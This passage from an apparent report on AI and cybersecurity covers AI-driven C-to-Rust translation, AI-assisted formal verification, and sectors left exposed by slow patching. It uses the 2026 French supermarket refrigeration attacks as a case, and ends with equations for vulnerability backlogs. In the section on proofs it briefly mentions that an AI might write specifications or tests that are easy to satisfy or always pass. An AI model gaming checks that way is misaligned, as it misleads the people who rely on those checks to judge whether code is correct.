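Neither team could read everything the AI wrote. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that teammates reviewed the changes at GitHub, but no human read all 800,000 lines. The engineers had to rely heavily on tests, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss undocumented behavior in the old program. Both projects had excellent tests and owners who wanted the change, but a small C library may have neither.

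### TRACTOR

DARPA's *TRACTOR* program (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automatically translate old C code into Rust of the quality and style a skilled Rust developer would produce. DARPA announced it in July 2024, and six teams started work in June 2025. One team, led by four universities, received $5 million to build tools whose translations people can verify (Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

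Programs could already convert C to Rust without AI. One, c2rust, follows the original so closely that most of its output is unsafe Rust and keeps the old memory errors. Wallach illustrates this with a three-line C program that prints a greeting. The c2rust version takes dozens of lines and still crashes if the user gives no name. A person would write a short, safe version that handles a missing name. This is better, but it doesn't behave exactly like the original, so someone has to decide which differences are acceptable.

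Intel's TRACTOR tool, IDEAS, automatically translates C programs into Rust piece by piece, starting with the pieces that others depend on. A model writes the translation, while ordinary software chooses what to translate and what context to show the model. The Rust compiler rejects any unsafe code in the main translation, and the tool retries until the code compiles or the attempts run out. Temporary wrappers connect the new Rust to the remaining C so that tests can run on a partly translated program.

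*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) tested automated translation from C to Rust on 80 small projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. The TRACTOR program's evaluators had designed the projects to include difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of the translated projects passed all their tests. With GPT-5.4, 63 passed at first, and 70 passed when the model was given test results during translation.

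A larger trial shows why passing the compiler isn't enough. Researchers translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for managing versions of source code, and a command-line program that uses it, deliberately leaving out the existing tests. The resulting code was entirely safe Rust and compiled, but several commands crashed immediately. In one place the code compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, and elsewhere the translation had left functions empty. Using an AI coding agent, the researchers needed eight hours of work and $6.50 to get an official benchmark script running. One command then gave output identical to the original's on a large project, but that leaves most of the library's behavior unchecked.

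Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that a translated program behaves like the original than to translate it, since many old programs have poor tests and no description except their own code. AI may help produce this evidence too. Intel used Claude Mythos Preview to write comparison tests for 68 small C libraries, and the tests covered an average of 88% of the possible branches in the code, at about $13 per library. When the team used these tests to guide translation, the results were as good as with tests written by experts. But tests can't show that two programs behave alike on inputs the tests don't include.

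### What the large targets would take

Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 a line. Bun's AI bill was about 31 cents per line of Zig, and Intel's bill for its first translation of libgit2 was about two cents per line of C. The two AI figures leave out people's time and, for libgit2, most of the testing. Even so, the price of writing the new code no longer looks like the main obstacle.

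The Great Refactor, proposed in 2025 by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, would use AI to rewrite critical open-source code in Rust. Its target is 100 million lines before 2030, for about $100 million. That is about a dollar a line, three times Bun's AI cost per line, which leaves some money for review. But 100 million lines is about 187 projects the size of Bun. If each took 109 days, 20 teams working without a break from January 2027 would finish in late 2029. Few open-source projects have Bun's tests or staff. There seems to be no public tally of progress.

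A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of replacing a billion lines of C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls the idea that a few engineers could do this in months dangerously naive. Microsoft later described the work as a long-term research project, according to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*. Bun's rewrite averaged about 1.5 million lines a month up to the merge, which is faster than the advertised rate, but only about 150,000 a month up to the stable release.

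A smaller effort could still remove much of the danger if it started with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside. Wallach, who wants to begin there, suggests that handwritten parsers may be behind as much as 80% of the published vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. In Chromium, the basis of Chrome, Google has already replaced the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format. Parsers are also easier to test than most code, because engineers can feed the same files to the old and new versions and compare the results.

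### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification deals with the logic errors that a safe language allows. It has three parts. The specification is a precise statement of what the code must do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification for every possible input, including those no test has tried. The checker is a program that rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

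This arrangement suits AI well because a model can try thousands of proofs and the checker will reject the bad ones, so nobody has to trust the model or read its reasoning. That avoids the main problem with AI-written patches and translations, which people have to review because passing the tests doesn't prove the code correct.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating system kernel that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C met their specification. The kernel took about two person-years to write. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into methods and tools that others could reuse. The full 20 person-years come to about half a person-day per line of code, and at that rate the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take about 90,000 person-years.

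AI has begun to lower the cost of verifying software. *VeruSAGE* (Yang et al., 2025) tested AI on 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in Rust, and the best combination of model and agent completed more than 80% of them. On seL4's own proofs, a small model trained for the purpose proved only about half of 660 theorems in early 2026. The larger models of late 2026 would probably do much better. But these tests gave the AI a specification and a system that experts had already designed for verification, whereas most software has no specification and wasn't designed to be verified.

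In another experiment, Kim Morrison, who works on the proof checker Lean, had Claude write a new version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean's programming language. Claude also proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. This shows that AI can produce both a usable program and a proof about it with fairly little human help. But zlib is an unusually good candidate for this approach, because one short sentence describes most of what its users want.

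### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it can miss flaws that the specification doesn't rule out. Suppose the specification for a login page states that anyone with the right password gets in, but not that everyone else stays out. A program that admits every visitor meets this specification, and the checker will accept the proof. The risk is greater if an AI system writes the specification as well, since it may choose one that is easy to satisfy. Arvinte and Cornelius mention a similar risk with AI-written tests, which can be designed so that they always pass. People still need to read the specification, which can be hard when a program has complicated rules about who may do what.

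The other gap is in the proof's assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written low-level code worked correctly. A later proof covered the compiled program on one type of processor, so users of that processor no longer had to trust the compiler, only the hardware.

Such assumptions matter in practice. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan ran a fuzzer on the verified compression library and found no memory errors in the proved code. He did find a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which Claude had not verified. An attacker needs only one such gap, but the proof narrowed the search to the parts it didn't cover, which helps defenders as well as attackers.

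For most software, full verification will probably remain limited to small, critical parts, such as encryption code or the component that separates one program from another. A rewrite in Rust gives weaker protection but needs no specification, so it can cover far more code in the same time.

### How many years it might take

The ranges below are rough judgments based on the cases above. They start when the owners decide to rewrite the software, which many may never do.

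| Software | First hardened release | Most users protected |
|---|---|---|
| Actively maintained library | 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Operating system kernel, parts most exposed to attack | 2 to 5 years | 4 to 10 years |
| Certified industrial controller | 2 to 6 years | 10 to 25 years |

Bun's 109 days is close to the best case for a library. Most libraries are smaller, but few have a million checks ready or a company paying for the work. Other programs also depend on a C library's exact interface, so the new version has to keep a C-compatible layer, usually with some unsafe code, until those programs change. The range for users is longer because some will wait for their suppliers to adopt the new version.

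A kernel has far more code, and much of it works with hardware that reviewers may not have. Ten teams working at Bun's pace could in theory translate and release 40 million lines in just over two years, but Linux's maintainers could hardly review it that fast. Android is a better guide, because it took six years to cut memory flaws from over 70% of vulnerabilities to under 20% across the whole operating system, and Google was only introducing its first production Rust driver in late 2025. AI could shorten this considerably if developers start with network code and file systems, which attackers can often reach. Some old drivers will probably stay in C for as long as people use them.

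Rewritten software will take longest to reach the controller, even though the controller's program may be small. Arvinte and Cornelius list low-level firmware, the software built into a device, as an open problem for translation. Google has used Rust in firmware for years, so the language isn't the obstacle. Suppliers sell Rust tools qualified for use in cars, and plan versions for aircraft and railways, but using a qualified compiler isn't enough to certify the finished product. The manufacturer has to show again that the controller is safe, and translating the code faster doesn't shorten the safety tests much. Even then, many plants will keep running the old version until they replace the device.

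## Sectors and regions likely to stay exposed longest

Some of the computers that run pumps, scanners and freezers will never get a security fix, while a browser or a cloud service can get one within days. How long these computers stay open to attack depends less on AI than on budgets, contracts, safety rules and the age of the equipment.

### A way to estimate exposure

A machine with a known flaw stays exposed until its owner installs a fix, replaces the machine or cuts it off from attackers. Let *F* be the wait until a fix exists, *A* the wait until someone may apply it, *I* the time to install it, and *R* the time until the owner replaces or disconnects the machine. Then

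exposure time = the smaller of (F + A + I) and R

If the maker has stopped issuing updates, *F* never ends and only *R* matters. To compare sectors, the exposure time also needs weighting by how many of the machines attackers can reach and by what a break-in would do:

risk = exposure time × share reachable from the internet × harm per break-in

Suppose hospital scanners go unpatched for ten years, but attackers can reach only one in 100 of them. That averages 0.1 years of reachable exposure per scanner. A home router that its owner keeps for three years after the last update is reachable for all three. The scanner is the bigger risk only if a break-in there does more than 30 times as much harm, which it might. This calculation is crude because it ignores intruders who reach a scanner through an office computer on the same network.

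### What each sector waits for

Hospitals often wait for device makers to supply security patches. Staff usually can't patch a scanner themselves because the maker has to confirm that it still works safely. The FBI warned in 2022 that medical devices commonly stay in use for 10 to 30 years, while the maker decides how long to update the software. Most security fixes don't need a new review by the regulator, and US law has required makers of new connected devices to plan for them since 2023, but older devices remain a problem.

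So far, attacks on ordinary computers have harmed hospitals more than attacks on medical devices. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments, but it infected only about 1% of the health service's diagnostic equipment. Most of the infected computers ran a supported version of Windows, and Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier.

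Water utilities mostly lack money and staff. About nine in ten of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected violated basic rules on risk assessments and emergency plans. In 2023 the agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations sued.

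Electricity companies have more staff and stricter rules. Operators of the main North American grid must check for new patches to their important systems at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days to install each one or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. A company can therefore comply while leaving a flaw unpatched for a long time, which may be sensible if patching it would require shutting down a substation.

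The need to avoid downtime also slows hardening in factories, where a controller may run for 20 years and the line stops only for planned maintenance. Attackers can stop production without reaching the controllers. When they broke into Jaguar Land Rover's ordinary business systems in 2025, the carmaker halted production for about five weeks, at an estimated cost to the British economy of £1.9 billion.

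Schools and local governments mainly use standard software that still gets patches, so their delays come from a lack of money and staff. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025. It sells another year of updates to businesses for $61 per computer but to schools for $1, so the fee rarely stops a school from getting them. Many schools have no one whose main job is security. AI agents easily found PaperCut servers at schools and universities. Thousands of US local governments lost a free security service in September 2025, when its federal funding ended and it began charging for membership.

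Banks have the staff and money to harden their software, but some of their core systems are decades old and hard to replace safely. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to online banking. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. After a case like that, a cautious bank may prefer to keep the old core and surround it with newer systems that it can patch and that attackers have to get through first.

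Home routers often no longer get updates from their makers, and their owners wouldn't notice if they did. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that Chinese state hackers had used hundreds of small routers to hide their attacks on American infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that the companies no longer supported. The owners suffered little direct harm and had little reason to replace a router that still worked.

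Cloud services and browsers are at the other extreme. Attackers can reach both at any time, but a flaw usually stays exploitable for only days after a fix is released. A cloud provider can fix its own servers without asking each customer, and Google has issued security updates for Chrome every week since 2023. Customers still have to patch any software they run themselves on rented cloud servers.

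The table ranks these groups by risk, highest first. The entries are rough judgments made by applying the method to the cases above and the refrigeration attacks described below.

| Group | Owners mainly wait for | Likely exposure to a serious flaw | Reachable from the internet | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sites with connected controllers, such as water utilities and shops | Money, a contractor or new equipment | Years | Often | High for water, moderate for shops |
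| Home routers and other unsupported devices | Replacement | Years | Nearly always | Low for owners, higher for others |
| Hospitals | Device makers | Weeks for computers, years for devices | Computers more than devices | Very high |
| Schools and local government | Money and staff | Weeks to months | Often | Moderate |
| Factories | A planned shutdown | Months to decades | Sometimes | High |
| Electricity grids | A planned shutdown | Months to years | Rarely | Very high |
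| Banks' core systems | A safe way to replace them | Years | Rarely | High |
| Cloud services and browsers | Very little | Hours to days | Always | High, but brief |

Ranked mainly by worst-case harm, hospitals and grids would come first. Grids rank lower here on the assumption that attackers can reach few of their controllers, which is worth checking for each company.

### Why attackers used to ignore small organizations

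*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many poorly defended organizations, which it calls trailing-edge organizations, have been safe only because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble. They rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a British government survey that the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

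The term describes how an organization behaves, so it can apply to a large company. The credit agency Equifax had a security chief and regular audits when attackers stole data on about 148 million Americans in 2017. Staff had patched most machines but missed one old application, and the company hadn't made the improvements an earlier audit recommended.

The economic argument is simple. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, *V* what the attacker would gain and *c* the cost of trying, the attack pays only if

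p × V > c

If an expert's attempt costs $2,000 and works one time in ten, a thief would lose money on average by attacking targets worth less than $20,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168. At that cost and the same chance of success, the threshold falls to $1,680. Many small firms may be worth between $1,680 and $20,000 to a thief.

The paper predicts that two other changes will lead to more attacks. People without technical skills will be able to launch them, and investigators will find it harder to identify the attackers because AI-written tools carry fewer traces of a particular group's habits. Attackers who don't expect to be caught have less reason to hold back.

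Breaking in is only part of a criminal's cost, however, because the criminal still has to find something worth selling or persuade a small firm to pay. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. AI can help sort stolen files and write ransom demands, but if *c* covers only the break-in, the formula overstates the profit from attacking small firms.

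### The supermarket refrigeration attacks

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of French supermarkets and spoiled fresh food by setting off the defrost function, which normally warms the equipment briefly to melt ice. According to early reports collected in Martin's *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (2026), the attack affected about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. The total later rose to about 700 sites. IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the security company Sekoia, adds that the attackers changed alarm settings so that maintenance staff wouldn't notice for hours. Retail directors thought the losses could reach tens of millions of euros.

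Many of the controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss. The company said in a statement to Everitt (2026, *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack*) that most affected units were either too old for updates or running outdated software. It had phased out one model in 2016 and ended support for another in 2021. Owners of those models could only replace or isolate them.

For the current model, the AK-SM 800A, Danfoss had released fixes for three flaws in March and August 2025, more than a year before the attack. But 74% of the French control panels that the scanning company Censys could see on 11 October still ran versions without all the fixes, according to Poireault's *France* (2026). In the formula's terms, *F* and *A* were over and *I* had already lasted 14 months.

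Patching might not have protected the supermarkets anyway. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told a Senate committee on 21 October that the attack needed no zero-day or advanced technique. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*, he said attackers could reach the controllers directly from the internet, with no firewall and only weak passwords protecting them. ANSSI has advised against such connections since 2014, but it cannot regulate how supermarkets connect their refrigeration.

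CISA has since reported attacks on Danfoss controllers through flaws from 2023 and 2025 that already had fixes, according to Cyberdine Systems' *Danfoss AK-SM 800A*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Strubel, since different attackers may have used different methods, and Sekoia couldn't confirm that the 2025 flaw was used in the first wave.

Owners in France responded by disconnecting. Censys counted 1,825 Danfoss control panels there on 11 October and 537 three days later, a drop of 71%. Patched and unpatched versions disappeared from the internet at about the same rate, so owners were evidently not updating them. In the rest of the world the number fell only from 1,166 to 966, or 17%. (Poireault gives the dates of those two figures in reverse, but Censys's worldwide total of 2,991 on 11 October shows the right order.)

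The second wave came on the night of 1 November and mostly hit other countries, where owners had had three weeks' warning. *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Belgium, Sweden and Ireland among these countries. Freezers at one Stockholm store reached 50°C. Danfoss counted at least 17 affected businesses in the Netherlands, including butchers and neighborhood shops, and a butcher near Antwerp lost meat worth about €15,000, according to Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026).

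Disconnecting may have protected the French stores, because with two-thirds of the French panels gone, the attackers had far fewer targets in France. But the attackers may simply have chosen other countries.

During the second wave, someone also tried a previously unknown flaw on Sekoia's decoy controllers. In mid-November Germany's cybersecurity agency warned that versions up to 5.3.2 were vulnerable and 5.4.0 was not (EconoTimes, *Germany Warns Operators to Secure Vulnerable Danfoss Refrigeration Controls*, 2026). Version 5.3.2 had been the latest in October, so even owners who had installed every update were open to attack. By 2 December Danfoss was working on a fix for another flaw (gHale, *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix*, 2026), and every owner had to wait for the company to finish.

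### Do the 2026 attacks support the argument?

The refrigeration attacks fit part of the trailing-edge argument, because the victims included tiny businesses that skilled criminals would once have ignored. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also observes that companies tend to invest in security only after they have been attacked, and the difference between the 71% and the 17% seems to fit that pattern.

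The profit motive doesn't fit this campaign. On 9 November, France blamed two units of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for it and described it as the first on French territory carried out purely for sabotage, according to Poireault's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (2026). A government that wants to frighten shoppers has reason to attack butchers even if each is worth less than $1,680, so low profits never protected small organizations from this kind of attacker.

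The attribution also took only four weeks. Investigators relied on internet addresses linked to Iran, words in Farsi and techniques the group had used before, the kinds of evidence that AI will probably erase, according to the paper.

Nobody has published evidence that the refrigeration attackers used AI. Attackers had already hit 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 stores in Israel in 2022, when AI was little help. But Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026) shows how AI could make such attacks easier. The security company Finite State gave an AI system a vulnerable version of the Danfoss software, without the source code or any hint of what to look for. The system found two of the three known flaws within hours, although Finite State didn't demonstrate a complete attack. Sekoia gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 a recording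 of the attempted attack on its decoys, and within minutes the model worked out what the flaw did.

The PaperCut campaign is the better test because AI agents did most of the work and the largest group of victims was in education. It is good evidence that AI lets one operator attack hundreds of small organizations at once, but weaker evidence that such attacks are profitable, since no one knows how much the operator earned.

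### What could keep the damage down

Disconnecting a controller works quickly and needs nothing from the maker. But many supermarkets connected theirs so that refrigeration specialists could monitor them remotely, and a shop without its own technician may soon reconnect. The lasting solution is a protected connection that only the specialists can use. Someone has to pay for and maintain that connection, and the equipment that provides it can have its own flaws.

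Many essential services can also fall back on manual control. When the same Iranian group took over a controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, staff switched to manual operation and customers kept their water. After attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, crews operated the switches by hand and restored it within hours. This works as long as there are enough trained people for all the sites under attack. An attack on 700 sites at once could overwhelm a contractor who looks after all of them, and utilities that have been automated for decades may have few people left who know the manual procedures.

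The variety of equipment across sites should stop one exploit from working everywhere, but the French attackers got around this at least in part. They also hit controllers from Copeland and its Dixell brand (Kovacs, 2026, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*). If weak passwords let them in, the same approach would work on almost any brand. Variety protects better against exploits for software flaws, but AI can reduce that protection too by making each product easier to study.

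A stronger objection is that attackers must understand machinery to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, spying or ransomware, and only a handful reached the machinery. In one of those, an intruder who understood an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system destroyed its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

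The French attackers needed much less knowledge, because defrosting is a normal function that anyone with access can start. An attacker's lack of knowledge gives less protection when equipment has simple controls that can do harm. A general-purpose AI model may also be able to explain an industrial process to someone who has the manuals, which would weaken that protection over time.

Attackers may not want to cause physical damage. Criminals prefer money, and a ransomware group that cuts off a city's water can expect far more police attention. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues, however, that restraint gets harder to maintain as more people become able to attack, and that attackers misjudge the consequences. The group that attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 said it hadn't meant to cause fuel shortages.

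Governments at odds with their neighbors have different motives. In late 2025, attackers tried to cut electricity and heating in Poland, the first coordinated destructive attack of this kind on an EU member, according to a French report published by Vie publique. The worst outcome was avoided, but the attempt suggests that an assumed lack of motive is a poor reason to leave a power company's equipment exposed.

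### Regional differences

Poorer countries are likely to keep unsupported equipment longer because replacing it costs more relative to their incomes. Unlicensed software adds to the problem. It can sometimes still get security updates, but some owners turn updates off for fear that one will disable their copy. BSA, a trade group for software companies, estimated that 37% of the software on the world's personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed. The share was 16% in North America and more than half in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. These figures are old, and BSA benefits from making unlicensed use look common.

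Security staff are scarce in most places, and the shortage is worse in some. In a World Economic Forum survey published in early 2025, 42% of respondents in Latin America and 36% in Africa lacked confidence that their country could respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 15% in Europe and North America. The survey measures opinion, but most respondents work in the field.

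Owners in rich countries also leave industrial equipment exposed to the internet. The United States has more than four times as many exposed industrial devices as Turkey, which comes second, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). Europe's share of the world total fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, and France was one of three countries responsible for most of the decline. But France still had more exposed Danfoss panels than the rest of the world combined. The share of those panels without all the 2025 fixes was similar in richer and poorer EU countries, at 74% in France, 76% in Belgium, 80% in Romania and 81% in Poland.

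Access to the best AI models may divide countries more sharply. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. Every other country depends on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them, and the US order of June 2026 showed that access can disappear within days.

Defenders who lose access to leading closed models can turn to open-weight models, but attackers get those at the same time, so defenders get no head start. They are about half a year behind an attacker who has found a way to use a leading closed model. A hospital in a country without access could still do a great deal with an open-weight model, because most of its problems are old flaws that any recent model can recognize. It also benefits when a company elsewhere uses a better model to find and fix a flaw in software the hospital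 runs, provided someone installs the update.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run open-weight models on their own computers, pool resources with their neighbors and keep investing in basic security. Almost none of these countries can train a leading model themselves. Basic security probably deserves the most attention in the short run, because a better model or a guarantee from Washington would not have fixed basic flaws such as an open connection to a freezer.

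### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's attempt to make manufacturers responsible for the security of what they sell. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to other devices or a network, including products made outside the EU. Its duties start on two main dates.

| Date | What manufacturers must do |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report flaws that attackers are using: a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
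| 11 December 2027 | Sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide free security updates throughout a stated support period |

The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. It must be at least five years unless the product won't last that long. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the end of the support period if that is later. A company that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

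This should shorten *F*, the wait for a fix, for new products. Home routers may benefit most, because the Act also requires automatic security updates where they make sense, so owners won't have to install fixes themselves. Industrial equipment will benefit less. The Act's preamble accepts that automatic updates may be unsuitable where they could interrupt operations, so a plant's owner will still have to arrange the downtime.

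The Act does much less for equipment already in use. The reporting duty covers older products, but the duty to provide updates applies only to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027 or are substantially changed after that date. A refrigeration controller sold the day before could run into the 2040s without the Act ever requiring its maker to update it. If the controller were sold a week later, the maker might end support in 2032 if it could justify a five-year period, though that would be hard for equipment that normally lasts 15 years.

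Medical devices, cars and aircraft fall outside the Act because they have their own EU rules. The Act will therefore change little about hospital scanners, though it will cover much of hospitals' other equipment. It also doesn't require buyers to install updates, choose strong passwords or keep controllers off the internet. The French supermarkets that hadn't installed fixes from 2025 would have been just as free not to install the fixes that the Act guarantees.

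## Mathematical models of discovery, attack and repair

If AI finds flaws ten times faster and people fix them at the old pace, most of the new findings will wait in a backlog. Several researchers have written equations to work out when faster discovery would still leave software safer. Nobody has measured all the inputs, so the equations can't forecast how many attacks will succeed. They are more useful for showing which steps have to speed up together.

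### Searching and patching in the 2022 models

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modeled the search for flaws separately from the race that follows disclosure. In their model of the search, discoveries become rarer the longer someone looks. If *C* is the number of flaws found in the first week and *t* is the number of weeks spent searching, then

flaws found per week = C / t^α

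where *α* measures how quickly the search dries up. Earlier experiments put it between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and at about 0.4 for people competing for bug bounties. If *α* is above one, the total approaches a limit. If it is below one, the total keeps growing. Starting from six flaws in the first week, the formula gives the bounty hunters about 97 flaws in a year. An AI system with the same start and an *α* of 0.04 would find about 270, because it would be much better at finding the hard ones. Lohn and Jackson warn that such a creative searcher could keep flooding defenders with flaws, while a fast one that soon runs dry is better suited to testing software before its release.

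One model of the race after disclosure multiplies the share of flaws that have an exploit by the share of systems that remain unpatched to estimate the share of systems exposed. It covers only flaws disclosed before a patch existed. On data from before 2022, exposure peaks at 41% of systems after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches faster barely changes these figures, because installation causes most of the delay. Installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25%, according to CSET's one-page summary, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without AI.

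That last result relies on an old measurement in which half of systems installed a patch within about 100 days. At that rate, if exploits were instant, half of all systems would still be exposed on day 100. Qualys's 2025 data imply a half-life of about 17 days, which would leave only about 2% exposed. Those data cover flaws that attackers were already using, at companies that scan for them, so the typical half-life is probably between 17 and 100 days.

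### A hidden pool and a backlog

Lohn and Jackson assumed that nobody has to wait for a busy repair team. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, adds that limit, along with a supply of new flaws. The model uses these quantities, with simpler letters here than in the paper:

- *U* is the number of hidden flaws, which nobody has found yet.
- *B* is the backlog of valid findings waiting for a fix.
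- *n* is the number of new flaws that programmers introduce each week.
- *x* is the number of hidden flaws that disappear each week without anyone finding them, for example because a team deletes or rewrites old code.
- *f* is the fraction of the hidden pool that defenders find each week without AI.
- *k* is the number of times faster they search with AI.
- *v* is the fraction of findings that are valid and worth fixing.
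- *m* is the largest number of flaws the team can fix in a week.

Defenders find *kfU* flaws a week, so the hidden pool changes by

change in U per week = n − x − kfU

The pool shrinks only while *x* + *kfU* is greater than *n*, that is, while people remove flaws faster than programmers add them. As the pool shrinks, discoveries slow until they match the new supply, *n* − *x*.

Only the valid findings join the backlog. While the team has at least a week's work waiting, it fixes *m* flaws a week, so

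change in B per week = vkfU − m

In the short run, the backlog stays under control if *vkfU* is less than *m*. In the long run, discoveries settle at *n* − *x*, so the condition becomes

v × (n − x) < m

Whether a permanent backlog forms doesn't depend on the speed of the search, *k*. Faster AI discovery can cause a surge of work that lasts for years, but the backlog becomes permanent only if programmers keep adding flaws faster than the team can fix them.

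### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, a program has 1,600 hidden flaws and gains 16 new ones a week. Defenders find 1% of the hidden flaws each week, which is also 16, and no flaws disappear without being found. Half of the flaws they find are worth fixing, which gives the team eight to fix each week. The team can fix ten, so no lasting backlog builds up.

This team has little room for more discoveries. Its short-run limit is *k* = 10/8, so a search only 25% faster is enough to start a backlog. If AI makes the search ten times faster, defenders find 10% of the pool each week, and valid findings jump from 8 to 80 a week. The hidden pool then shrinks toward 160 flaws. Solving the first equation gives the valid findings in week *t*:

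valid findings per week = 8 + 72 × e^(−0.1t)

Subtracting the ten weekly fixes and adding up the weeks gives the backlog:

B = 720 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)) − 2t

The 720 is half of the 1,440 flaws that the faster search removes from the hidden pool. The 2 is the team's spare weekly capacity, ten fixes minus the eight valid findings that still arrive each week. The table's last column repeats the calculation for a team that can fix 20 flaws a week.

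| Week | Hidden flaws | Valid findings per week | Backlog with 10 fixes a week | Backlog with 20 fixes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 690 | 34 | 435 | 335 |
| 18 | 398 | 20 | 565 | 385 |
| 36 | 199 | 10 | 628 | 268 |
| 60 | 164 | 8 | 598 | 0 |
| 200 | 160 | 8 | 320 | 0 |
| 360 | 160 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

With 10 fixes a week, the backlog peaks near 630 in week 36 and takes about 360 weeks, or seven years, to clear. Doubling the repair rate shortens that to about 60 weeks because spare capacity rises from 2 fixes a week to 12.

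If the team can fix only eight flaws a week, or if programmers introduce 20 new flaws a week instead of 16, valid findings eventually use all of the team's capacity, leaving a permanent backlog of 700 or more. At 24 new flaws a week, the backlog grows by two a week indefinitely. A company whose programmers use AI to write more code could easily reach 20 new flaws a week, since that is only 25% more than 16.

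Removing hidden flaws by other means also helps. If a rewrite removed four hidden flaws a week from the start, valid findings would settle at six a week instead of eight, and the backlog would clear after about 185 weeks instead of 360.

### Is the backlog dangerous?

Even with a backlog of 630, the program doesn't contain more flaws than before. At the start it had about 800 hidden flaws worth fixing. Every week programmers add eight more and the team fixes ten, so the total falls by two a week for seven years. Without the faster search, the team would have kept fixing eight a week and the total would have stayed at about 800.

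The danger therefore depends on whether attackers know about the flaws. If they can search as well as the defenders, a hidden flaw is about as dangerous as one in the backlog, and finding flaws early lets the team fix the worst ones first. If they can't, a list of 630 unfixed flaws gives them something new to steal, and every disclosure deadline that passes gives them another flaw to use. A team worried about leaks could slow its search to match the rate at which it fixes flaws. The total would still fall by two a week, but the team would have less choice about what to fix first.

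Faghani's model doesn't capture this trade-off, because only flaws in the backlog add to the risk, not hidden ones. Faster discovery can therefore increase the danger in the model but can't directly reduce it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for zero-days makes the opposite assumption, that a flaw stops being dangerous once defenders find it.

Faghani adds two ways for a surge of findings to make each open flaw more dangerous. One is overload in sorting the reports. If *A* is the number of valid findings per week, *H* the number the team can assess and *y* its sensitivity to overload, the quality of its decisions is

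quality = 1 / (1 + y × (A/H − 1))

whenever *A* is greater than *H*, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the team above can assess 20 findings a week and *y* is 1. When 80 arrive in the first week, quality falls to a quarter, and the model counts each open flaw as four times as dangerous. This overload ends after 18 weeks, long before the backlog clears.

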